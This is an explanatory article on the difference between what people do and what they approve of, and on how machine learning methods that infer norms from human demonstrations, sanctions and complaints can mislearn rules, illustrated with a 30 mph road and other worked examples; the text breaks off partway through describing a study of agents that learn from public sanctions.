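# Descriptive and injunctive norms when agents learn from human behavior

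## What people do and what they approve of

Social norms are the informal rules by which members of a group judge how to behave in a given situation, such as waiting your turn, keeping quiet in a library and not dropping litter. Few are written down. Children and newcomers learn them by watching other people, asking, and noticing which actions draw complaints. Engineers who build robots, self-driving cars and software assistants want these systems to follow social norms too. Because nobody can write out the full list, many engineers have their systems learn how to act from records of what people did.

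People often break rules they sincerely endorse. A driver can support the speed limit and still exceed it every morning. A log of that driver's trips records the speeding but not the driver's support for the limit, so a machine that learns from the log may learn to speed without learning the rule. It may also adopt biased practices that the people it learns from would disown if asked. Researchers disagree about whether and how an artificial agent can infer norms from behavior, partly because the word "norm" has two meanings.

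### Two meanings of "norm"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, and adds that they typically appear as common patterns of behavior sustained by sanctions and social pressure. This covers both what people do and what they think people should do. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes the two. A descriptive norm is what most people in a group do in a situation, while an injunctive norm is what the group approves of, demands or condemns there. They are easy to confuse because people usually do what they approve of. According to the paper, they also motivate people differently. If everyone does something, that is evidence that it works, and copying it saves thought. Approval and disapproval motivate through the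 prospect of social sanctions, meaning any reaction that penalizes a breach, from a frown to a fine.

Their first experiment took place in a hospital parking garage, with 139 visitors who were walking back to their cars. The researchers had either cleaned the floor or strewn it with handbills, candy wrappers, cigarette butts and paper cups. A few seconds after each visitor left the elevator, an assistant walked past and, in half the cases, dropped a large handbill in plain view. At the car, the visitor found an identical handbill under the windshield wiper, partly blocking the driver's view. The garage had no trash cans, so visitors could either take the handbill into the car or drop it on the floor. A hidden observer recorded which they did.

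Of the visitors, 41 percent dropped the handbill on the littered floor and 11 percent did on the clean floor. The assistant's littering widened this gap, raising the rate from 32 to 54 percent in the littered garage and lowering it from 14 to 6 percent in the clean one. If visitors had simply imitated the assistant, both rates would have risen. Cialdini and colleagues concluded that the falling handbill drew attention to the floor, and so to the evidence of what other people do there.

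Neither shift was statistically significant on its own, but the difference between them was. The odd drop in the clean setting did reach significance in a later study of 484 dormitory residents, in which 3.6 percent littered when a single watermelon rind lay on the floor, compared with 10.7 percent when the floor was bare. *Social Norms*, a textbook chapter by Verdugo-Lauterio, Degollado-Cohen and colleagues, reports that a 2021 replication again found that the state of the surroundings affects littering, but also that one piece of litter can be enough to lead people to break the rule. The general effect of surroundings looks solid, but the evidence that a single piece of litter reduces littering looks weaker.

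The broad effect is what matters for a machine that learns from behavior. American society generally condemned littering, yet the share of people who littered in the garage ranged from 6 to 54 percent, depending on the litter already on the floor and a stranger's behavior. Someone who watched only the worst of the four conditions would correctly learn that about half the people there drop their handbills, but wouldn't learn that their society has a rule against littering.

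A further experiment, with 127 visitors to the garage, tested the effect of disapproval. The researchers got the idea on a windy day, when litter had blown into a neat line against a wall, as if someone had swept it, and almost nobody littered. They littered the floor heavily and in half the cases swept the litter into three piles. When the assistant dropped a handbill, 45 percent of visitors littered amid scattered litter and 18 percent did beside the piles. When the assistant only walked by, sweeping made almost no difference (33 against 29 percent). The piles were just as much evidence that people litter, but they were also a sign that someone disapproved. Cialdini and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure what visitors were paying attention to. They also note that a person who litters next to neat piles may discourage others simply by looking especially obnoxious.

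### Expectations and demands

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri locates norms in people's beliefs about one another. In the account that Bicchieri (2006) gives in *The Rules We Live By*, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it exists and applies to the situation, and prefer to follow it on condition that they hold two beliefs. One is an empirical expectation: that enough other people follow the rule. The other is a normative expectation: that enough other people expect them to follow it and think they ought to, perhaps with sanctions in reserve. Take away either belief and the preference to conform lapses. (Moral rules are different in this respect, since allegiance to them tends not to depend on what others do, as Bicchieri (2014) argues in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*.)

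A norm can therefore exist while hardly anyone follows it. People may know a rule and be willing to follow it, but break it because they no longer expect others to follow it. Bicchieri describes a culture where many people condemn corruption and the law forbids bribes, but bribery is widespread and tolerated. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers, mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbor could offer help and create a debt. They also hunted alone and in secret to avoid meeting anyone they would have to share with. Norms of reciprocity and sharing explain this behavior, even though an observer would have seen very little of either.

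When people's expectations about what others do conflict with their expectations about what others think right, they seem to follow the first, empirical kind. *Do the right thing* (Bicchieri and Xiao, 2007) reports experiments with the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. The dividers received information that pointed toward selfishness or fairness. When the information about what others did conflicted with the information about what others thought right, the dividers' beliefs about what others did predicted their choices, while their beliefs about what others thought right had no significant effect. A laboratory game is limited evidence about behavior elsewhere, but if the result generalizes, conduct is least informative about approval when the two diverge.

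Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm with machines in mind. It is an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a context, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction (prevalence) and demand that others follow it (normative demand). Putting milk in coffee is a widespread preference, since many people do it but nobody demands it of anyone else. Getting in line to buy the coffee is a norm because people also expect it of each other. Demand ranges from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and Malle and colleagues suggest a scale on which 0 means prohibited, 0.5 optional and 1 prescribed. As a first approximation, they would estimate demand partly from prevalence, together with other factors such as the severity of the consequences, but they hold that neither component reduces to the other. When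 customs change, strong demand can outlast the behavior, and people may almost all comply with a rule that is only mildly demanded because complying benefits them.

The two accounts differ over rules that most people break. Bicchieri can call such a rule a norm that people are not currently following. The definition by Malle and colleagues requires that people demand that others follow the rule and that enough people actually follow it. A rule that most people break can meet the first condition but may not meet the second, depending on how many followers are "enough". Neither account requires sanctions, so a group may uphold a norm without ever having had to punish anyone.

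Crossing the two components gives four kinds of case:

| | People approve of it | People disapprove of it |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | Standing in line to order coffee | Bribing an official where bribery is widespread and tolerated |
| **Rare** | Picking up litter that a stranger dropped | Pushing to the front of the line |

Counting actions shows how common a behavior is, but not whether people approve of it. A learner that equates the common with the right will adopt bribery where it is common, and will treat picking up a stranger's litter like jumping the queue, because both are rare. People neither approve nor disapprove of putting milk in coffee, but in a count of actions it looks just like queuing. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* offers a partial remedy, which is to treat uniform behavior as a hint that a norm exists. On a hot beach, for example, people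 line up for ice cream in an orderly, uniform way and then eat it in all sorts of ways. Prohibitions are harder to detect, because when people comply there is usually nothing to see.

### A road with a 30 mph limit

In a simple example for comparing learning methods, a road has a posted limit of 30 mph. Cars pass a sensor 100 times, 70 times at 35 mph and 30 times at 30 mph. Most of the drivers say that people should keep to the limit. The numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy, but real drivers also exceed posted limits.

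Here the descriptive norm is 35 mph and the injunctive norm is 30. The prevalence of compliance is 30 percent, while the demand for it is high. If the police and other drivers usually let the extra 5 mph go, the faster passages are tolerated violations, meaning common breaches of an acknowledged rule that mostly draw no sanction. The sensor records only speeds, so a learner has evidence of what drivers say about the limit only if someone collects it separately.

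Each passage is a demonstration, a recorded sequence of situations and human actions from which an agent can learn. Most demonstrations are longer, such as a drive across town with thousands of small decisions.

**Imitation learning** trains an agent to choose the actions that the demonstrators chose. In its simplest form, behavioral cloning, the agent estimates how likely each action is in each situation by counting:

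P(action | situation) = (times people took the action in the situation) / (times the situation occurred)

On the road this gives 0.7 for 35 mph and 0.3 for 30 mph. An agent that draws its actions at random from these probabilities will speed on seven trips in ten. One that always takes the most likely action will speed on every trip, which is more often than the people it learned from. Practical systems replace the table of counts with a neural network so that they can handle situations that aren't in the record, but the network is still trained to match what people did.

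**Inverse reinforcement learning** infers people's goals from their behavior, in the form of a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies this function and the agent learns by trial and error to score well. Inferring a goal is useful because it carries over to new situations better than a list of actions does, but many goals fit the same behavior. If every outcome has zero reward, for example, any behavior is optimal. Researchers therefore add assumptions. A common one, from work by Ziebart and colleagues in 2008, is that people are noisily rational, meaning that the probability of a course of action rises exponentially with its reward. People are then more likely to choose better options but sometimes choose worse ones.

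Under this assumption, the 70 to 30 odds on the road imply that driving at 35 is worth ln(70/30), or about 0.85 units of reward, more than driving at 30. An agent that maximizes this reward always drives at 35. The drivers may still care about the limit, but care more about saving time. We can't tell from the record, because a strong wish to hurry minus a strong respect for the limit can leave the same 0.85 as a weak wish to hurry and no respect for the limit.

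**Constraint inference** takes the goal as known and asks what is forbidden. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) describes it as detecting the constraints that help to explain a demonstrator's behavior. If a shortcut would have served the known goal and nobody took it, something probably rules the shortcut out. This sounds much closer to learning a norm. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the idea a simple form that later researchers built on. They assign a demonstration d, under a proposed set of constraints C, the probability

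P(d | C) = exp(reward of d) / Z(C) if d obeys C, and 0 if it does not

where Z(C) is the sum of exp(reward) over everything a person could do without breaking C, which makes the probabilities add up to one. (The formula is exact only where actions have certain outcomes.) The algorithm multiplies these probabilities over all the demonstrations and looks for the constraints that make the product largest. The rewards are given, so the choice of C matters in just two ways. It must not forbid anything that a demonstrator did, and it should forbid as much as possible of what people pursuing the goal would otherwise have been likely to do.

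Applying that method literally would ban every action missing from the record. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one simple constraint at a time and stopping when the fit improves by less than a set threshold. In a test with 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor, the algorithm inferred the obstacle in the middle from their paths, but it also inferred three blocked squares that did not exist.

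The method fails in the driving example. The known goal is to arrive sooner, with a reward of 0 for driving at 30 mph, 1 for 35 and 2 for 40. With no constraint, the formula predicts that about two thirds of drivers will do 40. Nobody did, so a constraint is likely. The true constraint, "no faster than 30", gives each of the 70 faster passages a probability of zero, so the probability of the whole record is also zero. A single passage at 35 would have been enough. "No faster than 35" allows every recorded passage and makes each about three times as probable as it was with no constraint. It also predicts that 73 percent of drivers will do 35, very near the actual 70. The algorithm therefore infers a limit of 35 mph, which fits the data extremely well.

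Scobee and Sastry note that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, and they leave relaxing this requirement to future work. One of their examples is a speed limit, which they group with the limited power of a car's engine, assuming that no recorded drive will violate either. That assumption is safe for the engine, but drivers can break the law, and a model that gives violations zero probability treats the speed limit as physically impossible to exceed. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from Scobee and Sastry's formulation, and McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extended it to settings where outcomes are uncertain and people differ in how much risk they accept.

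All three methods put the agent at 35 mph or close to it. Even a million passages in the same proportions would only make the agent more confident in the same answers. To arrive at 30, it needs another kind of evidence or a reason to discount some of what it has.

### Five views on where norms should come from

Researchers studying groups of interacting software agents have tried one such addition. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes work by Mahmoud and colleagues that distinguishes descriptive norms, which emerge from what agents do, from injunctive norms, which others explicitly reinforce. The learner can then look for reinforcement as well as frequency. This definition also narrows the idea of an injunctive norm, because it excludes rules that people endorse but never enforce, like the limit on this road.

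Researchers give five main answers to the question of where an agent should get its norms.

- **Conduct.** What people do is good evidence of the norms they live by, and if 70 drivers in 100 choose 35 mph, that may say more about the working rule than the sign does.
- **Sanctions.** An agent should watch what people punish and complain about, so the speed that matters is the one at which other drivers honk or the police pull someone over.
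- **Conduct weighted by approval.** An agent should still learn from demonstrations, but people should first rate how acceptable each one is, so that the 30 slower passages can outweigh the 70 faster ones.
- **Exemplary people.** An agent should learn only from demonstrators whom others judge to behave well, and leave the average driver out of the record.
- **Stated principles.** No record of human behavior is enough, however carefully someone filters it, and an agent also needs principles in explicit form against which it can judge what people do.

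## The view that conduct is good evidence of norms

People who trust conduct as evidence treat a written rule, such as a posted speed limit, as an approximate statement of the norm. They learn the details from what people do, such as how strictly the rule applies and which exceptions everyone accepts.

### The case for learning from conduct

Written rules leave out much of what people need to know. In *Two Cheers for Anarchism*, James C. Scott (2012) describes how Paris taxi drivers protest new fees or regulations by all obeying the entire traffic code at once, which brings traffic to a halt. On ordinary days traffic moves because drivers disregard many of the regulations and know from practice which ones to disregard and when. Unions call the protest tactic working to rule. Workers at the machinery maker Caterpillar also used it, by going back to the engineers' official procedures, which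 were slower than the methods the workers had devised on the job. A machine that learned to drive in Paris from the code alone would obey all of it, as the protesting drivers do, and would obstruct traffic.

Practice also includes duties that no document mentions. When teachers in Hawaii worked to rule in 2012, they stopped coming in early to plan lessons and arrived exactly when school started, according to Labor Notes' *Ways to Not Quite Strike* (2019). *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that human contracts are usually, and perhaps necessarily, incomplete, and that people rely on culture and law to fill in the missing terms. An agent that works from instructions alone does not have culture and law to draw on.

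Sometimes practice becomes the rule. Scott gives the example of walkers who cut across a corner until the groundskeepers pave the shortcut. In France, people who proved a long-standing practice of trespass could establish a legal right to continue it.

But work-to-rule actions also show that a practice can work smoothly even if people don't endorse it. Labor Notes describes dockworkers who reminded each other to obey stop signs, the 15 mph limit and the crane protocols, and productivity dropped dramatically. Five union members had died on the job in the six months before negotiations, so the faster way of working involved risks that the workers objected to. A record of a normal day at the port would include both sensible improvisation and dangerous haste.

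What people give up to act a certain way is better evidence of a norm than how often they act that way. Hunger is enough to explain why someone eats an apple, but if the same hungry person walks past ripe apples on a neighbor's tree, a norm against taking them would explain the sacrifice. Psychologists call this kind of reasoning inverse planning. For example, if someone takes a difficult route, that suggests they thought the goal was worth the effort. However, *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) reports that when participants saw two people walk away from a food truck without sharing, divide a burrito with a knife, or bite into the same one, their conclusions from the action depended on the relationship between the two. A sacrifice shows that something mattered more to the person than what they gave up, but that might be a norm, affection, or fear.

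An agent that acts as people do also fits in better among them. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tested this in simulated traffic. They trained a driving program among copies of itself, a method called self-play. The program gained a point for reaching its destination and lost one for colliding or leaving the road. Programs trained this way learn to avoid one another, but they may settle on conventions that no human driver shares, so the researchers added a penalty for departing from a simple model that imitates human drivers, built from 30 minutes of recorded driving.

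Adding human data cut the driving programs' rate of at-fault collisions among replayed human traffic from 2.1 to 0.7 percent. A leading imitation learner with 52 days of driving data had a rate of 1.6 percent. The programs with the human data also kept larger gaps and yielded at intersections, and only 2 percent of their at-fault collisions changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 23 percent for programs without the data. The replayed cars could not react, so Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how far the results carry over to real roads. The results are a good reason to follow descriptive norms in traffic, but that reason holds whether or not drivers approve of what they do.

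The last argument is practical. Engineers can record what people do without asking anyone for a judgment. Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that the recordings need not show the agent's own task. To build a shopping robot, for example, they would use data on people shopping or wandering in any commercial district, which is easier to gather than data from inside a supermarket.

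### Inferring rules from what people give up

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, turn the argument about acting against self-interest into an algorithm. They assume that nearly everyone follows one shared set of rules while pursuing their own interests. The learner starts with a list of candidate rules, gives each a low probability, and watches for people apparently acting against their own interests in ways a rule would explain. *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) applies the same assumption to healthcare.

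After each observed action, the learner updates every candidate by Bayes' rule:

new probability of the rule ∝ P(action | rule is in force) × old probability of the rule

It calculates the middle term with the same noisily rational, exponential formula used in inverse reinforcement learning, but subtracts a penalty from the value of any action that breaks a rule.

In the experiments, taking an apple added 1 unit of reward, breaking a prohibition subtracted 1 unit, and each candidate rule started at a probability of 5 percent. Suppose someone next to a ripe apple on another's land chooses only whether to take it. If there is no rule against taking it, the formula predicts that people take the apple 73 percent of the time and leave it 27 percent. If there is a rule, the two units cancel out and people do each half the time. Leaving the apple is therefore 1.86 times as likely if the rule exists,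 so seeing it once raises the rule's probability from 5 to about 9 percent. Ten such observations in a row raise it to 96 percent, just over the 95 percent at which the learner begins to comply. Seeing someone take the apple lowers the odds that the rule exists by about a third. In Scobee and Sastry's method, by contrast, a single violation rules the constraint out.

Assuming that people share the same rules saves the learner a lot of time. Ten people who each leave one apple provide as much evidence as one person who leaves ten, and the learner doesn't have to work out what each person privately thinks the rules are.

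Oldenburg and Tan tested the method in a simulated grid with apple orchards, private territories and a river that gradually filled with dirt. Three experienced agents followed five norms, including a ban on taking apples from someone else's territory, a duty for the "cleaner" to clean the river once it was more than 30 percent dirty, and a duty for the "farmer" to give the cleaner apples in return. A fourth agent watched and had to find these norms among 68 candidates. It learned most of the five within 300 steps. Earlier methods, which adjust an agent's habits through trial and error, needed millions of steps.

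The learner also accepted many norms that did not exist. By the end, it had found 83 percent of the real norms on average (its recall), but only 32 percent of the norms it had accepted were real (its precision), or roughly four real norms and nine false ones. Precision had been 47 percent a quarter of the way through and fell as the learner observed more. When the experienced agents followed only one norm, final precision was 6 percent.

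One cause was that the agents never entered certain states, for reasons unrelated to any ban. The cleaner kept the river fairly clean, so nobody moved around while it was more than 55 percent dirty, and the learner inferred that moving was forbidden then. Oldenburg and Tan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". They resemble the blocked squares that Scobee and Sastry's algorithm inferred around a real obstacle.

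The other cause is less worrying. The learner updated each candidate norm as if it were the only one, to keep the calculation manageable, so it could accept several versions of the same norm. The list included six weaker versions of the cleaner's duty, with thresholds from 35 to 60 percent dirt. An agent that performs the real duty also performs all six, so accepting them would lower the precision score without changing how the agent behaves. A mistaken ban on moving, by contrast, would stop an agent from doing harmless things.

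The learner also missed a real norm. The farmer often failed to pay because it first had to catch up with the cleaner, and after 300 steps the learner assigned an average probability of only 40 percent to the duty to pay. It often concluded that no such duty existed, when the duty was hard to fulfill, as many human duties are.

In another experiment, Oldenburg and Tan put three learners together without any experienced agents. Each learner tried out possible norms, the others took its behavior as evidence, and the group converged on a shared set. Many of these norms were pointless, such as not moving while facing east. A learner that assumes shared norms exist can help create them, and the method does not check whether they are any good.

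### Rewarding what most people do

Wu and Lin's earlier method, ethics shaping, doesn't try to identify rules at all. An engineer writes a reward for the task, such as reaching a carton of milk quickly, and the method adds or subtracts a bonus according to how people behave:

total reward = task reward + H

- H = −cₙ × D if the agent is more likely than people to take the action, and people almost never take it
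- H = +cₚ × D if the agent is less likely than people to take the action, and people nearly always take it
- H = 0 in all other cases

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each available action, one takes the agent's probability times the logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probability and people's, and then adds up the results. D is zero when the agent acts exactly as people do. The engineer chooses the weights cₙ and cₚ, as well as the thresholds for "almost never" and "nearly always". (Cornelisse and colleagues' penalty uses the same kind of measure, but applies it to every action.)

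This view assumes, as Wu and Lin state openly, that most people behave ethically under normal circumstances, whatever they are doing. If so, people with very different goals will act alike mainly where ethics is involved. Joggers and shoppers take different routes, but both will stop for an injured person.

Wu and Lin tried the method in three simulations. In the first, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 room to fetch milk, with 16 babies on the floor, five of them crying. The task reward counts only the milk and the number of steps, so the robot has no reason to avoid a baby or comfort one. With ethics shaping, it walked into fewer of the quiet babies and comforted more of the crying ones. It comforted more than the simulated people did, because the robot planned ahead and they walked at random. In the second simulation, a car learned to avoid injured cats without a significant increase in collisions.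 In the third, it learned to pick up elderly people with dementia who were stranded in traffic, and scored slightly lower on the driving task as a result.

None of the data came from real people. Wu and Lin generated the "human" walks in the milk task with a program that followed the two rules about babies 95 percent of the time. The experiments therefore show that the method can pass on good behavior when nearly everyone behaves well, but they don't test whether real people behave that well.

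The formula also uses rarity as a stand-in for wrongness, a weakness that better data would not fix. If few enough people pick up strangers' litter, a robot that does so will lose reward for it.

### Turning demonstrations into duties

Scheutz and Little (2025), in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, draw much stronger conclusions from each demonstration. When their learner first sees a demonstrator act in some situation, it records the action as obligatory there. If it later sees a different action in the same situation, it reclassifies both as permitted. It treats anything it has never seen as forbidden. The learner then practices its task using only obligatory and permitted actions, so that it won't break any norms while learning.

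Scheutz and Little tested this in a simulated supermarket, where the first task was to walk to the shopping baskets. From 1,000 demonstrations, the learner found an obligatory action in 278 of the 349 locations it had to consider. With little left to learn, it reached the baskets nearly every time from the start, while an ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 rounds of practice to do well. The demonstrations again came from software, a program they had trained on the same task and penalized for each norm violation, such as bumping into a shelf.

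Most of those 278 "duties" are not norms in any ordinary sense. No shopper is obliged to step north rather than east on the way to the baskets. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action the learner treats as obligatory may just be the best one available, and that a "forbidden" one may just be inefficient. Their second algorithm gets closer to real norms by comparing whole shopping trips. From two trips with different shopping lists, it extracted the duties to get a basket, put food in it, pay, and leave. Paying is a real norm, but putting food in the basket is just what shoppers come to do, and someone who finds nothing they want is free to leave without buying anything.

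The first algorithm also does not count how often people choose each action. If one customer in 1,000 walks past the checkout without paying, the algorithm classifies paying as optional rather than required.

### When the demonstrators break the rules

All three methods depend on demonstrators who mostly comply with the norms, and real people comply less reliably than these demonstrators do. Scheutz and Little's method requires complete compliance. Wu and Lin's requires most people to behave ethically, and Oldenburg and Tan built their experienced agents to treat the five norms as certain.

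Defenders of learning from conduct can reply that a learner does not need perfect demonstrators if it models their mistakes. Oldenburg and Tan's formula allows for lapses. In the apple example, it predicts that 27 percent of people will leave the apple if there is no rule and 50 percent if there is one. If more than about 38 percent leave it, the probability that there is a rule rises in the long run, even if most people break the rule. At 30 percent, the rate of compliance on the 30 mph road, the learner would grow ever more certain that there is no rule.

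A more accurate model of people can move that point. If the apples are so tempting that only 5 percent of people would leave them without a rule, then 30 percent compliance suggests that something is holding people back. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a learner that allows for false beliefs and strong temptations, and found that it could draw the same kinds of conclusions about people's preferences as human judges did. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports that errors about people's goals shrank consistently as the assumed model came closer to their real behavior.

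Such a model is hard to get. The same 2022 paper proves that, in the worst case, an arbitrarily small mistake in the model can cause a large mistake about the goal. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) describes an attempt to learn people's biases from data. Even when the researchers supplied some of the true goals, they gained much less accuracy from learning the biases than they lost by using a neural network to model how people plan.

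The reply fails when violations are systematic and shared. Random mistakes scatter, so a rule plus noise explains them well. But suppose everyone leaves their neighbors' apples alone except on the far side of the river, where everyone takes them. "Don't take apples, except across the river" now fits the record better than the original rule with some noise. The whole village might accept this exception, as with the regulations that Paris drivers ignore, or the villagers might habitually rob the people across the river and condemn the practice if asked. The record of who took which apples is the same in both cases. A learner that adopts the exception treats what is common as right, as people often do.

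Violations are also rarely independent. Scott describes how drivers on a highway with a 55 mph limit settle at around 65 by watching one another, each relying on the surrounding cars for protection from the police. A thousand drivers who speed because the others do provide much less evidence about what drivers approve of than a thousand separate decisions would, but a model that assumes independent errors gives both the same weight.

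## The view that norms should be learned from sanctions and complaints

Supporters of learning from sanctions would record how other people react to an action, as well as the action itself. These reactions can reveal a rule that most people break. If nobody objects when someone doesn't do what everyone else does, the common behavior may be only a habit.

### Habits and rules

In *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguishes a group's habit of going to the cinema on Saturday nights from its rule that men bare their heads in church. Most members do both. Nobody need object if someone skips the cinema, but people treat a man who keeps his hat on in church as being at fault and press him to take it off. Both the critics and the people they criticize, apart from a few hardened offenders, think this criticism is justified. For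 a rule to exist, at least some members must also see the behavior as a standard for the whole group, which Hart calls the internal aspect of rules. Chess players, for example, all move the queen in the same way and also think everyone should.

Shapiro (2006), in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, interprets this attitude as a commitment to follow the rule, to criticize people who break it, not to object when others criticize them, and to use words like "ought" and "wrong". It doesn't require moral approval, since a judge might apply the law only to earn a salary. A machine could observe most of these signs of the attitude.

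Perry (2012), in *Rules, Reasons, and Acceptance*, argues that Hart's account has serious problems and proposes an "acceptance theory" instead. Hart's account also fits awkwardly with rules that most people break, because Hart, like Malle and colleagues, requires that people generally follow the rule. But someone who rejects that requirement can still accept that criticism is evidence of a rule.

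### An actor and a judge

Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, modeled how people infer a norm from an action and the reaction to it. They set descriptive norms aside because people can learn those by watching. In the model, an actor may or may not comply with a possible norm, and a judge who sees the actor fail to comply either objects or says nothing. Both also have desires about what happens. Any norm applies to both people, so the judge's reaction is evidence about a rule that binds the actor.

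Tan and Ong compared three causal theories that ordinary people might hold about norms:

- In the fully connected model, a norm changes what people want and also affects their actions directly.
- In the joint effect model, a norm affects actions alongside people's desires but does not change those desires, so duty and desire are separate.
- In the desire mediation model, a norm affects actions only by changing what people want.

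Tan and Ong tested the models on 200 Americans, who read two illustrated stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant with a tray return station and leaves the tray behind. Casey, whom Bailey hasn't noticed, can ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. In the other, Avery throws crumpled paper onto a city street while Darcy watches. For each story, some participants estimated how likely the norm was in the first place, what the characters probably wanted, and how they would act with and without a norm. Tan and Ong used these answers to set the models' probabilities. Other participants saw what the characters did and then judged how likely the norm was. The researchers compared these judgments with the models' predictions.

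In both stories, participants' belief in the norm fell when they saw the actor violate it and rose again when the judge objected. It did not recover when the judge said nothing. The models reproduced these judgments closely, with the following correlations:

| Model | Trays | Littering |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
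| Desires only, no norm | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norm only, no desires | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Tan and Ong favor the fully connected model because it has the highest average correlation and because participants said that norms affect both what people want and what they do. In the tray story, though, it did worse than both of its main alternatives and no better than a model without any norm. The experiment is stronger evidence that people learn from rebukes than that any one causal model is correct. Many participants were already certain that the norms existed before they saw anyone act. The study also didn't test whether people's conclusions were right.

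An example with invented numbers shows how the reasoning works. Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a town has a norm of returning trays. People leave their trays 60 percent of the time if the norm exists and 90 percent of the time if it doesn't. After the newcomer sees one person leave a tray, Bayes' rule gives

P(norm | violation) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.4

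Then a bystander tells that person to take the tray back. Suppose bystanders rebuke 30 percent of people who leave trays if the norm exists and 2 percent if it doesn't, since a few people will complain about anything. The newcomer's belief rises sharply:

P(norm | violation and rebuke) = (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.02 × 0.6) ≈ 0.91

Three more people then leave their trays, and nobody says anything. Each of these events has a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 if the norm exists and 0.9 × 0.98 ≈ 0.88 if it doesn't. The newcomer's belief falls to 0.83, then 0.69, then 0.52, close to where it started.

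The single rebuke has a large effect because a rebuke is 15 times as likely if the norm exists as if it doesn't. With these numbers, a learner that never saw anyone return a tray would still grow more confident in the norm over time if bystanders rebuked more than about a quarter of the violations. A learner that looked only at conduct would conclude there was no norm.

### Learning from complaints, removals and penalties

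A complaint can convey several things at once. If a cleaning robot reaches for a mug and someone says "Don't, that's Casey's!", the robot can learn that the mug is Casey's, that it must not pick the mug up, and that Casey's ownership is the reason. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system that draws all three conclusions and ran it on a Baxter robot. The system stores norms as logical rules, such as "throwing away an object is forbidden if anyone owns it". When a person forbids an action, the system searches for a general rule that covers the case without covering actions that people have allowed. When a person allows something that a rule forbids, the system narrows the rule.

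Sometimes it is unclear whether a complaint reveals a new rule or a new fact. Suppose the robot knows it must not throw away people's property, and someone stops it from throwing away a block that seemed to have no owner. Either somebody owns the block or there is a rule the robot hasn't learned. The robot normally keeps its rules and infers that the block has an owner. It looks for new rules only if more than 10 percent of the permissions people have given it conflict with its existing rules.

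In a simulation with 20 blocks, the system had to throw away every block the rules allowed it to, without knowing the rules in advance. It made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a system that assumed everything was allowed. When the task was to collect the blocks, it again made 6.3 mistakes, compared with 8.75. It learned quickly from a few complaints, but the simulated instructor corrected every mistake and never complained without cause. If nobody corrected an action, the system recorded its own judgment as right, which is safe with a perfect instructor but not with an owner who may have left the room.

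Online moderation offers far more data. On Reddit, volunteer moderators run separate communities called subreddits and remove comments they find unacceptable. For *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018), Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues collected 2.8 million comments that moderators of 100 subreddits had removed over ten months. For each subreddit, they trained a program called a classifier to tell removed comments from those left up. They then ran all 100 classifiers on every removed comment to predict which other subreddits would have removed it.

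When nearly all the classifiers agreed, the researchers inferred "macro" norms, such as those against personal attacks, misogynistic slurs, and racist or homophobic abuse. They also found "meso" norms, which only some groups of subreddits enforce, including one against comments that only say thanks. "Micro" norms belong to a single subreddit. On a forum for science questions, for example, moderators remove answers that use high-school science to explain new discoveries. Most of the norms did not appear in the subreddits' written rules, and about half of all subreddits have no written rules. The classifiers were only moderately accurate, with an average F1 score of 71.4 percent. This score combines the share of real removals that a classifier finds with the share of its predicted removals that are correct.

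In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) had software agents learn norms from the penalties they imposed on one another. In one of their games, agents plant and eat berries of three colors. Each color grows faster the more of the field it occupies, so everyone benefits if the group settles on a single color. But half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. An agent can "zap" a nearby agent, which freezes it for a while. If the frozen agent is zapped again soon afterward, it loses 10 points.

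Every agent receives a record of every zap, along with every occasion when an agent could have zapped another and didn't. From this record, each agent trains its own classifier to predict whether the group would punish what it sees. It then earns an extra reward for punishing as the group would:

- +α if it punishes when the classifier puts the chance of group disapproval at 50 percent or more
- −β if it punishes when the classifier puts the chance lower
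- 0 if it does not punish

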